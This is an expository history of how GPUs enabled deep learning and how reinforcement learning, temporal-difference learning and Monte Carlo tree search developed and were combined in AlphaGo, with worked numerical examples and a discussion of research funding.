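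The programme's larger contribution may have been to bring scattered researchers together. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, came together in it (Farrow, 2019, *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*). Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. Ilya Sutskever, who studied under Hinton in the early 2000s, told Toronto Life that the lab had about ten students, that jobs and funding were scarce, and that "we were outsiders".

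### From finding text to AlexNet

Researchers began running neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA existed. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to find text in images. Their network examined an 11 × 11 window of pixels around each point and decided whether the point belonged to text. Like other researchers at the time, they had to express the matrix multiplication as drawing operations. The card was about 20 times faster than a CPU and gave almost the same answers. Preparing the data took 88% of its time, and the multiplication only about 6%. Oh and Jung ran only a trained network on the card and left GPU-friendly training for later research.

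Andrew Ng's group at Stanford trained deep belief networks on a gaming card, the Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, which had 240 processors and a gigabyte of memory (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*). Deep belief networks, which Hinton had helped to develop, learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Published ones had between about 1.6 million and 3.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the Stanford group wanted to train networks with 100 million.

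They ran into the same bottleneck as Oh and Jung. Their system took 20 milliseconds to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, and it spent most of that time copying data between main memory and the card. To reduce the copying, they kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large, infrequent batches.

Training then ran 12 to 72 times faster than on a dual-core CPU, and the largest networks gained the most. For a network with 45 million parameters, a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. A four-layer network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. The comparison was fair because the CPU ran highly optimized code. A design that used many small matrices ran only about ten times faster. The experiments measured speed, and the idea that larger networks would also give better answers was still mostly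 a hope.

The next experiment tested accuracy. Many researchers believed that back-propagation alone could not train deep networks, because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. Methods that prepared each layer separately, like the Stanford group's, were popular for this reason. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether deep networks only needed more training time. Nobody had been able to find out, because training a big network could take months on an ordinary computer.

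Working in Switzerland, they used a GTX 280 graphics card and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. To stop their networks from memorising the digits, they rotated, stretched and distorted every training image differently in each round. The card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than a CPU. Their best network had 12 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours, and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. At one-fortieth of the speed, the same run would have taken about six months.

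The previous record was 39 errors, and a difference of four digits could easily be luck. The result was important because the method was so simple. Back-propagation from the 1980s, with no separate preparation of the layers, did at least as well as far more elaborate techniques.

Digits are easy to recognise, though, and sceptics could reasonably doubt that the approach would work on ordinary photographs. A 2012 contest put it to the test. The contest was based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs assembled by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses.

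Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's in Toronto, worked with Sutskever and Hinton on the entry that became known as AlexNet. The network had 60 million parameters, too many to train on one gaming card, so Krizhevsky split it between two Nvidia GTX 580s with three gigabytes of memory each. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers, which limited the data copied between them. Training took five to six days.

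The entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, but even a single network had an error rate of only about 18%. The paper said that faster GPUs and bigger data sets should improve the results further. Within a few years, most computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks. AlexNet also did not use layer-by-layer pre-training, the technique the CIFAR circle had championed, so the programme seems to have mattered more for keeping people in the field than for the method they favoured in 2006.

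Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits this success to three unorthodox bets: Hinton's on neural networks, Li's on a giant data set, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's on using GPUs for more than graphics.

### Google's cats and Nvidia's library

In 2012 a Google team that included Ng announced that a network had learned to recognize faces and cats from unlabelled YouTube images. The network had over a billion parameters, and training it took 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines, which few universities could afford.

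Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated some of the experiments on three machines. Each had two ordinary processors, four Nvidia GTX 680 gaming cards and a very fast network link, because slow data exchange between machines would have cancelled out the speed of the cards. The three machines could train a billion-parameter network in a couple of days. In a network of 1.8 billion parameters, the best single unit told faces from other images 88% of the time, compared with 65% for guessing. With 16 machines, the team trained a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days, but it did slightly worse, scoring 86.5% on faces and 69% on cats, compared with the smaller network's 73% on cats. They had not yet found a way to turn the extra size into better results.

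Ng's co-authors included Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia. According to Dally, their collaboration began over breakfast in 2010, when Ng, Dally's Stanford colleague, told him about using thousands of Google's processors to find cats on the internet. Dally thought GPUs could do the job with far fewer chips. The year may be slightly off, since the Google project started in 2011. In an interview on Nvidia's blog, Dally said he assigned Catanzaro to work with Ng in 2011.

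Ng's group had already published its GPU results in 2009, so Nvidia did not discover the link between GPUs and neural networks, despite how the anecdote sounds. The breakfast mattered because it got Nvidia's attention. In the interview *Working AI*, Catanzaro recalled that people at the time thought neural networks "a little old fashioned" and unlikely to solve important problems.

The collaboration also showed that good GPU code was hard to write. The Stanford group's first version of its main calculation reached 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Catanzaro had been writing a small library of ready-made routines for neural networks so that other programmers would not have to repeat this work. Nvidia's software team panned his prototype in early 2013, according to Air Mail, but the company turned it into a product, cuDNN, and released it in 2014. Programmers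 could then call routines that Nvidia had tuned for each new chip, and the popular tools for building neural networks came to rely on them.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses this history to argue that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. She points out that most of the components of deep learning existed by 1989, but the field took about three more decades to accept deep learning. She attributes much of the delay to CPUs, whose narrow channel to memory made them a poor choice for multiplying large matrices. Researchers built some special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these suited the logic-based programs then in fashion, and chips for neural networks had no consumer market to pay for improvements. Researchers later found a new use for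 gaming chips, which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke".

Hooker worries most about current ideas that could be good but look bad for years because they run slowly on today's hardware. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images that was meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's specialized AI chips, which are optimized for ordinary matrix multiplication.

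The experiments support much of this. The Swiss group used an old algorithm that many had written off, and it worked once a graphics card made it 40 times faster. Coates's group even changed its network to suit the chip, grouping together units that took input from the same patch of the image. This turned the work into dense matrix multiplication and raised the speed from 300 billion operations a second to 885 billion. Hooker overstates one case. She says that Coates's group matched Google's result with two CPU cores and four GPUs, but it used 24 cores and 12 GPUs, still a tiny fraction of Google's 16,000 cores.

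*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on language research, objects that researchers can shape hardware as well as adapt to it. They can write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, and so help to create a market for them. Neural networks have influenced chip design. Peddie (2025), in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI*, describes how Nvidia added circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, and number formats that trade precision for speed. But manufacturers did this for a method that was already profitable, which gives supporters of capsule networks little reason to expect the same for theirs.

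A stronger objection is that the word "lottery" suggests the match between neural networks and GPUs had nothing to do with merit. Moving data takes so much more energy than arithmetic that designers will always favour methods that do a lot of arithmetic on little data. A method that can use this arithmetic, and keeps improving as more of it becomes available, has a lasting advantage. Hardware was also not the only thing missing. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) attributes the revival to new algorithms and new sources of training data as well as computing power. A GPU in 1995 would have sped up training, but on data sets so small that rival methods still did better. Google's experiment also shows that a large network could run on CPUs if somebody paid for 1,000 machines.

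Hardware therefore better explains when the revival happened and why small laboratories led it than why neural networks won. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on approaches that existing chips can handle.

Specialization has gone much further since Hooker wrote. In late 2026 most of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, and nearly all leading AI models train on GPUs or on rival chips designed for the same matrix arithmetic. Peddie counted 138 companies in 18 countries making or designing AI processors in October 2025. Newer GPUs also exchange data over very fast links, because large models no longer fit on two cards, or even eight.

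### Two fields with other aims

GPUs and neural networks were developed for different purposes. Graphics engineers wanted better-looking games, and CUDA's developers mainly had scientific simulation in mind. Hinton and the other early neural-network researchers wanted to know how brains learn. The researchers who first combined the two, such as Oh and Jung, had an immediate problem to solve and used a cheap graphics card already on sale.

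On its own terms, CIFAR was funding blue-sky research. It required no product, and its programme's goal of building learning machines was so broad that almost any progress would have counted. But the Swiss result came from a directed project called "Intelligent Fill in Form", which suggests software for processing paperwork. The Swiss government's innovation agency and a company called Lifeware paid for it. Oh and Jung had a grant from their own university. By 2013, Google and Nvidia were already paying for parts of the work.

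It is harder to establish whether CIFAR's money made the revival more likely. The Swiss group got its result outside the programme, so someone would probably have shown that deep networks worked even without CIFAR's support. But AlexNet came from Hinton's laboratory, and he probably could not have kept as many students through the lean years without steady funding. The National Academies conclude that funders should keep supporting fields through such periods, but all their examples are fields that recovered, and many neglected fields do not.

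A few people foresaw parts of what happened. In the 1980s, Hooker notes, Hinton and others argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. In 1992 Hinton wrote in *Scientific American* that many new applications would become feasible, but he said this depended on discovering how evolution had solved the problem of learning. In 2005 Ian Buck, who went on to build CUDA at Nvidia, published a paper with two Microsoft researchers on running machine-learning algorithms, including a small neural network, on graphics cards. The speed-up was modest. At least one of CUDA's creators therefore knew about this use before the first CUDA chip went on sale, though nothing suggests that it shaped the chip.

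## AlphaGo's methods before AlphaGo: reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo tree search

AlexNet learned from labelled photographs. A Go player rarely has such labels for its moves, because an early stone can decide the game hundreds of moves later, and nobody can say for certain which stone did. AlphaGo handled this by combining neural networks with two older methods. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program chooses a move by building a tree of possible continuations and scoring them from many simulated games. The two methods had different founders and sources of funding, and developed mostly separately until about 2007.

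### An Air Force scientist and his hedonistic neurons

Harry Klopf was the senior scientist for machine intelligence in the avionics directorate at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Biologists of the 1970s generally explained living things by homeostasis, the tendency to keep quantities such as body temperature steady. Klopf thought steadiness only served a further goal. In his theory, an organism tries to get as much as it can of something like pleasure, and so does each of its neurons.

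Richard Sutton recalled, in Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, that Klopf was also disappointed to see machine learning reduced to pattern recognition, and "got the Air Force to fund the program at the University of Massachusetts". The programme was set up to find out whether Klopf's theory had any merit.

Learning from reward was an old idea by then. Alan Turing had proposed a machine governed by pleasure and pain in 1948. Wesley Clark, who later designed the TX-2, and Belmont Farley programmed a computer to learn from reinforcement in 1954, and Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing itself. But by the 1970s most AI researchers had moved on to expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists.

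Andrew Barto joined the Massachusetts group as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977. Sutton was then studying psychology at Stanford and reading everything in the library about learning machines. He found only one author, Klopf, who put rewards at the centre of learning, so he wrote to him. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the letter led to a lunch and then to Sutton joining the project in 1978.

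The Air Force Office of Scientific Research set loose terms, asking for annual reports and a final report, according to Barto's account in Communications of the ACM, *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*. The three professors in charge saw that the newcomers were making progress and left them mostly alone. For about five years Barto didn't have to teach, attend faculty meetings or even publish, and he found the reports easy to write because the group was learning so much.

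Barto and Sutton examined Klopf's theory and rejected parts of it, but kept a distinction between two kinds of feedback. Most learning programs received the correct response and reduced their error, while a program that learns from reward receives only a score. Barto compares this to a film-maker who sees the percentage of good reviews but can't tell from it what the film should have been. The film-maker has to try something different next time and see whether the score goes up.

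Unlike a system trained on labelled examples, a reinforcement learner has to choose between the action that has worked best so far and an untried one that might be better. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation dilemma, and it later became central to Monte Carlo tree search.

### Temporal-difference learning

Rewards often arrive late. A chess program that gets its only reward at the end of the game has to work out which of its forty moves deserved the credit. Sutton's doctoral thesis of 1984 offered a solution, which he called temporal-difference learning, and he published the standard account in 1988. The learner keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out from each situation. After each step it moves the old estimate a little towards the new one:

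V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the situation before the step, V(s′) is the estimated value after it, and r is any reward received during the step. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, makes a move, and reaches a position where its estimate is 0.8. There is no reward yet, the step size is 0.1, and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. The new estimate for the earlier position is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53.

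The program learns this before the game is over. If it later blunders and loses, a method that waited for the final result would lower its estimate for the earlier position to 0.45, even though that position was fine. The temporal-difference rule instead lowers its estimates for the positions near the blunder.

The drawback is that the result of a game affects the values of earlier positions slowly. Suppose a program wins three games in a row by passing through the same three positions, A, B and C, all first valued at 0.5, and a win counts as a reward of 1. In the first game only C changes, to 0.55, because the positions that follow A and B were still valued at 0.5. In the second game B rises to 0.505, and in the third A rises to 0.5005. Sutton's more general version, TD(λ), speeds this up by immediately passing part of each correction back to earlier positions.

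Sutton and Barto took the underlying idea from theories of animal learning, in which a signal that predicts a reward comes to act as a reward itself. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells in the brain respond to changes in predicted reward much as the formula suggests. Barto says the data showing this connection did not exist when the method was invented.

### TD-Gammon

Charles Anderson, who like Sutton wrote his doctorate under Barto, combined reinforcement learning with back-propagation in his 1986 thesis. The first convincing demonstration of the combination came a few years later with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM.

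TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated each side's chances from a backgammon position. After each roll of the dice, the program picked the legal move that led to the best estimate. It then used the temporal-difference rule and back-propagation to adjust the network's weights. Tesauro's previous backgammon program had learned from moves that experts preferred, but TD-Gammon started with random weights and learned by playing both sides. After 1.5 million games, one version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

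Some of the success came from Tesauro's knowledge of backgammon, since the strongest versions also used inputs he had designed by hand. The game may also suit the method unusually well, because the dice lead to positions the program would never have chosen, so it explores without being programmed to. The success did not carry over to Go, where programs still evaluated positions at about the level of a beginner.

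### Who supported reinforcement learning

The National Science Foundation replaced the Air Force as the main funder and, like the Air Force, wanted reports rather than devices or patents. Barto told Axios, in *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, that he sometimes could not get funding because his subject was out of fashion and he would not change it. Companies filled some of the gap. Sutton spent nine years at the research laboratory of GTE, a telephone company, and published his 1988 article while there. Later he was an unpaid, part-time researcher at Massachusetts while he and Barto wrote the field's standard textbook, published in 1998.

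NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* credits a long list of the foundation's programmes with making Barto's contributions possible. But the list includes the National Robotics Initiative, which began in 2011, a year before Barto retired and long after the main ideas were in place.

Klopf chose the subject but let Barto and Sutton decide how to pursue it. The Air Force wanted to know whether the theory had any value, and would have been as satisfied to learn that it had none as to get a new method. Barto calls the work "purely curiosity-driven", and the terms of the project support that description, though he is the main source and was writing in defence of federal research funding. He mentions no military case that he or Sutton had to make, which is notable because the Mansfield Amendment had passed only seven years earlier.

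Klopf, like Licklider, was a government scientist who thought a whole field was going the wrong way and found money to change it. Licklider expected the people he funded to adopt his approach, but Klopf's group was free to dissect his theory. The group's reinterpretation of the theory proved most valuable, and Barto describes it as "our interpretation of what he was suggesting".

Playing games was a foreseeable use of reinforcement learning, since Samuel's checkers program already existed. Nothing in Barto's or Sutton's recollections suggests that anyone in 1977 expected the field to produce a theory of dopamine or a technique for tuning chatbots.

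The Air Force money plausibly made a difference. Most of the field had dismissed the idea, and few other funders would have paid two novices to spend five years on it. Barto later had trouble getting grants for such work when proposals were judged on how fashionable they were.

### Why Go resisted the usual methods

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capturing enemy stones by surrounding them and trying to control more territory than the opponent. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function, which may do little more than count pieces. They then work backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. This method fails in Go for two reasons.

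Go is harder than chess for computers for two reasons. First, it has more possible moves. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 per turn, compared with 37 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.6 billion sequences in Go and 1.9 million in chess. Second, counting stones is a poor way to judge who is winning, because a player who is behind in territory often has the better strategic position.

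The second difficulty is probably the more serious. Beginners and programmers often use a 9 × 9 board, on which Go has fewer possible positions than chess and about as many legal moves per turn. Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that chess methods still could not produce a program that beat experienced players on this smaller board.

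### Random games as a judge

Bruce Abramson had already proposed a way to evaluate positions without expert judgement, for reasons unrelated to Go. Textbooks described an evaluation function as measuring a position's "strength" or "promise", and he wanted a definition precise enough to test. Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, defined the value of a position as the average result if both sides played at random from there to the end. The reasoning was that a strong position should be easier to win from, even for a bad player.

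*Expected-outcome* (Abramson, 1990) presented the sampling of random games as a general model for two-player games. A test of this idea used Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. One program picked moves by sampling random games, and its opponent used a formula designed by an expert. Neither looked ahead. The random sampler won 48 of 50 games, but it took up to an hour per move, while its opponent never needed more than two seconds. The match therefore showed only that random games contain useful information.

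Bernd Brügmann, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, came to much the same idea through physics. Physicists find low-energy arrangements of atoms by simulated annealing, in which a computer makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer of the bad ones. Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) adapted this to choosing a move. His program, Gobble, played hundreds of largely random games to the end and gave each move the average result of all the games in which it had appeared. Apart from the rules, almost the only Go knowledge in the program was an instruction not to fill in the empty points that keep its own groups alive.

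Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. Brügmann put Gobble at about 25 kyu on the 9 × 9 board, better than a beginner but much worse than the leading programs, which relied on hand-written Go knowledge.

Brügmann explained that more games would help because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games. If results vary by about 100 points, it takes around 10,000 games to measure a move to within one point. His personal computer played several hundred games in about a minute, so measuring one move that precisely would have taken at least ten minutes.

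In *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go*, Coulom (2009) wrote that people did not take Brügmann's program seriously. On the program's information sheet, Brügmann gave its goal as "Have fun with computer go" and listed his interest as quantum gravity, with a few Go experiments on the side. By 2009, according to Coulom, a program could play 5,000 random games a second on the full-size board. Brügmann had lacked, among other things, a computer several hundred times faster.

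### Growing a tree

Gobble's approach had another weakness that speed alone could not fix. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds the one good reply out of 50. An opponent who plays at random will miss it 98% of the time, so the move appears to be a strong one, and playing more random games only makes this misleading estimate more precise. To evaluate the move correctly, the program has to account for the opponent finding the good reply.

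Around 2000, a small group in Paris that included Bruno Bouzy took up random games again. Bouzy added a search tree but permanently discarded moves that did badly in early samples, sometimes including the best one. Rémi Coulom, at the University of Lille and the French computing institute INRIA, thanked Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot for introducing him to the subject. His program, Crazy Stone, gave more games to moves that looked good but always kept a small chance of trying the others.

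Gelly and colleagues divide the resulting method, Monte Carlo tree search, into four phases, which the program repeats until it runs out of time:

1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree, taking the highest-scoring move at each step, until it reaches the edge of what it has stored.
2. **Roll-out.** From there it plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
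3. **Update.** It adds the result to the count of games and wins for every position it passed through in the tree.
4. **Growth.** It adds the first new position of the roll-out to the tree.

In the example with 50 replies, the good reply soon has a better record for the opponent than the other 49. The search then follows it more and more often, and the original move's 98% falls sharply. The tree grows deep along sensible lines of play and stays shallow elsewhere.

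Coulom also had to decide what value to pass back up the tree. He found that averaging all the games underestimates a position's value, because the average includes bad moves the program tried. Taking the best move's value overestimates it, because with few games the apparent best move is often the luckiest. Crazy Stone therefore moved gradually from the average towards the best value as games accumulated. Coulom tuned the mixture on 1,500 positions with a procedure similar to the temporal-difference method, adjusting it until the estimate after a given number of games matched the estimate after twice as many.

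Crazy Stone won a nine-program online tournament on the 9 × 9 board, but Coulom attributed the win largely to luck because the tournament had only six rounds. In his longer tests, Crazy Stone beat Bouzy's program Indigo in 61% of 100 games. It lost most of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program, but its win rate rose from 25% with four minutes to think to 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen.

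### The UCT rule

Coulom had devised his rule for sharing out the games partly by trial and error. In the same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, of a research institute of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, published a more principled rule in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated each position in the tree as a row of slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to divide his coins between the one that has paid well and the ones he has hardly tried. Statisticians had studied this problem for decades and had good rules for it.

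The rule, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), gives each move a score and picks the highest:

score = W ÷ N + C √(ln T ÷ N)

W is the number of wins after the move, N is the number of times the program has tried it, and T is the number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term is the win rate. The second is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant C, which is large for moves with few tries.

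Suppose C is 1 and a program has tried only two moves from a position. It has won 6 of 10 games with move A and 2 of 4 with move B, so T is 14.

| | Win rate | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A, 6 wins in 10 | 0.60 | √(2.64 ÷ 10) = 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Move B, 2 wins in 4 | 0.50 | √(2.64 ÷ 4) = 0.81 | 1.31 |

The program tries B, even though A has the better record, because four games are little evidence. If B loses, its score falls to 1.14, still just above A's 1.12, so the program tries B again. If B loses again, its score drops to 1.01 and the program goes back to A.

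Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of simulated games grows. The proof does not guarantee that this happens quickly. In practice, the method saves work by neglecting poor moves early. A program that looks ten steps ahead and ignores half the moves at every step does about a thousandth of the work of searching them all.

They tested UCT on artificial game trees and on a sailing problem, in which a boat has to cross a grid in changing wind. In the sailing problem, UCT needed far fewer samples than two established methods. They did not test it on Go, although they intended to try real games later. They were interested in planning in general, meaning any task in which a program must choose a series of actions and can simulate the results. A Hungarian science foundation grant and an academy fellowship paid for the work.

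The same idea appeared earlier in operations research, the mathematics of running complex systems efficiently. Fu (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describes an algorithm that he and three colleagues developed in 2002 and published in 2005. It used almost the same score to decide which actions to sample, but did not save what it learned about a situation for later visits. Coulom and the Hungarian pair cited it. Fu points out that Coulom's paper first used the words "Monte-Carlo tree search" in a sentence describing this algorithm.

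### MoGo and the rise in strength

MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT, began with an internship by Yizao Wang, a student at the École Polytechnique, who worked on it with Sylvain Gelly, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report in *MoGo* that the program entered a 9 × 9 server in July 2006 with an Elo rating of 1650 and was the top program there by early August, at 1920. With that 270-point gap, the August version would be expected to score about 83% against the July one.

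Two additions helped MoGo most. First, its roll-outs stopped being purely random and followed small patterns of sensible play around the last move. Second, it shared information between related positions. In Go a good point is often good whether a player takes it now or ten moves later, so MoGo credited a move with the results of every simulated game in which it appeared at any later stage. This was Brügmann's old way of scoring moves, placed inside a tree and phased out as direct evidence built up. With this addition, MoGo played best when the constant C was zero, which removed the exploration bonus that defines UCT. The bonus was no longer needed because later play in the simulated games already provided information about neglected moves.

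The two research lines met in MoGo. In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), Gelly and Silver used temporal-difference learning to estimate values before the game, and the tree search started from those estimates. David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo project, was then at the University of Alberta, where Sutton had been a professor since 2003. MoGo did not use the learned values for long. Its best later results came from combining statistics on expert games with hand-written knowledge.

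Before 2006 the strongest traditional programs ranked about 6 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server. By the time of the 2012 review, the Monte Carlo program Zen ranked 4 dan, nine ranks higher, or roughly nine handicap stones. This put it in the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players. Programs also began to win games against professionals.

| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Board | Stones given to the program |
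|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 19 × 19 | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori | 19 × 19 | 8, then 7 |
| 2009 | Fuego | Zhou Junxun | 9 × 9 | None |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun | 19 × 19 | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori | 19 × 19 | 6 |

The table lists only victories, so it overstates the programs' strength, and the server ranking is the better measure. A program that needed a six-stone handicap to beat a professional was still far from playing one on equal terms. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, judged that the gap had narrowed greatly but that the best humans were still far stronger.

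### A contest with a declared goal

Computer Go does not look much like blue-sky research. It had tournaments, an annual Olympiad and public ratings. Researchers called it a grand challenge and knew what success would be. Gelly and colleagues wrote that the field was awaiting a triumph like Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

The objection is a good one for Coulom and the MoGo team, who were trying to win. But a field's shared ambition is different from a funder's requirement. Gelly and colleagues thank Canadian, European and Taiwanese public bodies, including a European network for machine learning. Their list of grants does not show what work each one was meant to fund, and some may have named Go, but it does not point to any single programme set up to beat a professional. The goal also did not dictate a method, and several of the necessary ideas came from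 people who were not competing. Abramson was looking for a definition, Brügmann was working for fun, and Fu's group and the Hungarians were studying decisions in general.

The contests probably made it easier to ignore Brügmann in 1993, because his program lost to ones built on hand-written knowledge, and tournaments reward a program's current strength regardless of its prospects. In 2006 competition helped Monte Carlo tree search spread. MoGo rose to the top of a public server within weeks, which gave other developers a reason to switch, and by 2012 programs using the method held all the top places.

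The researchers therefore chose the problem, and as far as the record shows, their funders made few specific demands. No single funder can claim to have made the breakthrough much more likely, because three groups in three countries developed closely related algorithms between 2002 and 2006, and all had access to faster computers.

Even the inventors of these algorithms sometimes misjudged their uses. Brügmann expected random games to supplement expert knowledge, but they became central to every strong program. Coulom wrote in 2006 that searching the whole 19 × 19 board with one tree "does not seem reasonable", but MoGo won the Olympiad on that board the following year.

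## AlphaGo: how the parts were put together, and on what machines

By 2015 the two strongest Go programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, which both relied on Monte Carlo tree search, had reached 6 dan on the KGS server, the level of strong amateurs. AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind assembled AlphaGo from "fairly standard pieces", most of which her reinforcement learning students at Cornell already know. DeepMind improved these pieces, worked out how to combine them, and ran them on far more computers than earlier Go researchers had.

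### Choosing moves worth considering

No program can examine every continuation in a game of Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. A program can consider fewer moves at each turn and judge a position without playing on to the end. AlphaGo used a neural network for each.

The policy network picked the moves worth considering. It treated the board as an image, and its 13 layers detected patterns of stones much as AlexNet detected patterns in photographs. DeepMind trained it to predict the next human move in about 30 million positions, taken from 160,000 games by strong players on the KGS Go server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best result from any other research group. The input included some Go knowledge, such as how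 many empty points surrounded each group of stones. With only the board and recent moves as input, its accuracy was 55.7%.

AlphaGo played better with a faster, slightly less accurate network. To predict 57.0% of moves, the researchers averaged the most accurate network's predictions over eight rotations and reflections of each position, which took 55 milliseconds. The match version predicted 55.4% of moves but took under 5 milliseconds. With the more accurate network, AlphaGo's search won only 5% of its games against the same search with the match version, because in a timed game the search gained more from examining ten times as many positions than from the extra accuracy.

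DeepMind also trained a much cruder predictor, the rollout policy, which only matched small patterns of stones. It was right 24.2% of the time but took two millionths of a second per move, so AlphaGo could use it to play simulated games to the end.

### Judging positions through self-play

DeepMind then improved a copy of the policy network by reinforcement learning, having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program used REINFORCE, a rule Ronald Williams had published in 1992, to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After about 1.3 million games, the copy beat the original more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead, although Pachi simulated 100,000 games for every move. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won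 11% against Pachi.

The original network worked better inside AlphaGo's search than the copy improved by self-play, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because the original had learned from human moves, which are more varied, whereas self-play had trained the copy to concentrate on a single move. The improved copy was still useful for generating games to train another network.

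That other network was the value network, which estimated from a position alone who would win. DeepMind first trained it on human games, and it memorised their results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could recognise the game instead of judging the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network was no longer memorising. A single estimate was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the improved policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

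### The move-selection formula

AlphaGo's search grew a tree of continuations, like the Go programs before it. For each move a in position s, it stored three numbers: the probability P that the policy network gave the move, the number of times N the search had tried it, and its average result Q, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At each step down the tree it followed the move with the highest score:

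score = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total tries from s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

A move's score is its record so far plus an exploration bonus, as in the UCT rule. UCT treated all untried moves alike, but AlphaGo gives a larger bonus to moves that a strong human would be likely to play. For the match against Fan Hui, DeepMind set c, the constant that weights the bonus, to 5.

Suppose the search has made 100 tries from a position, and look at three of the moves.

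| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 84 | 5 × 0.40 × 10 ÷ 85 = 0.24 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 16 | 5 × 0.10 × 10 ÷ 17 = 0.29 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 5 × 0.001 × 10 ÷ 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 |

The search tries B next, although A has the better record. It hasn't yet tried C, which hardly any strong player would choose.

When the search reached a new position at the edge of the tree, it judged it in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and the rollout policy played one quick game to the end, with result z. AlphaGo combined them as

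V = (1 − λ)v + λz

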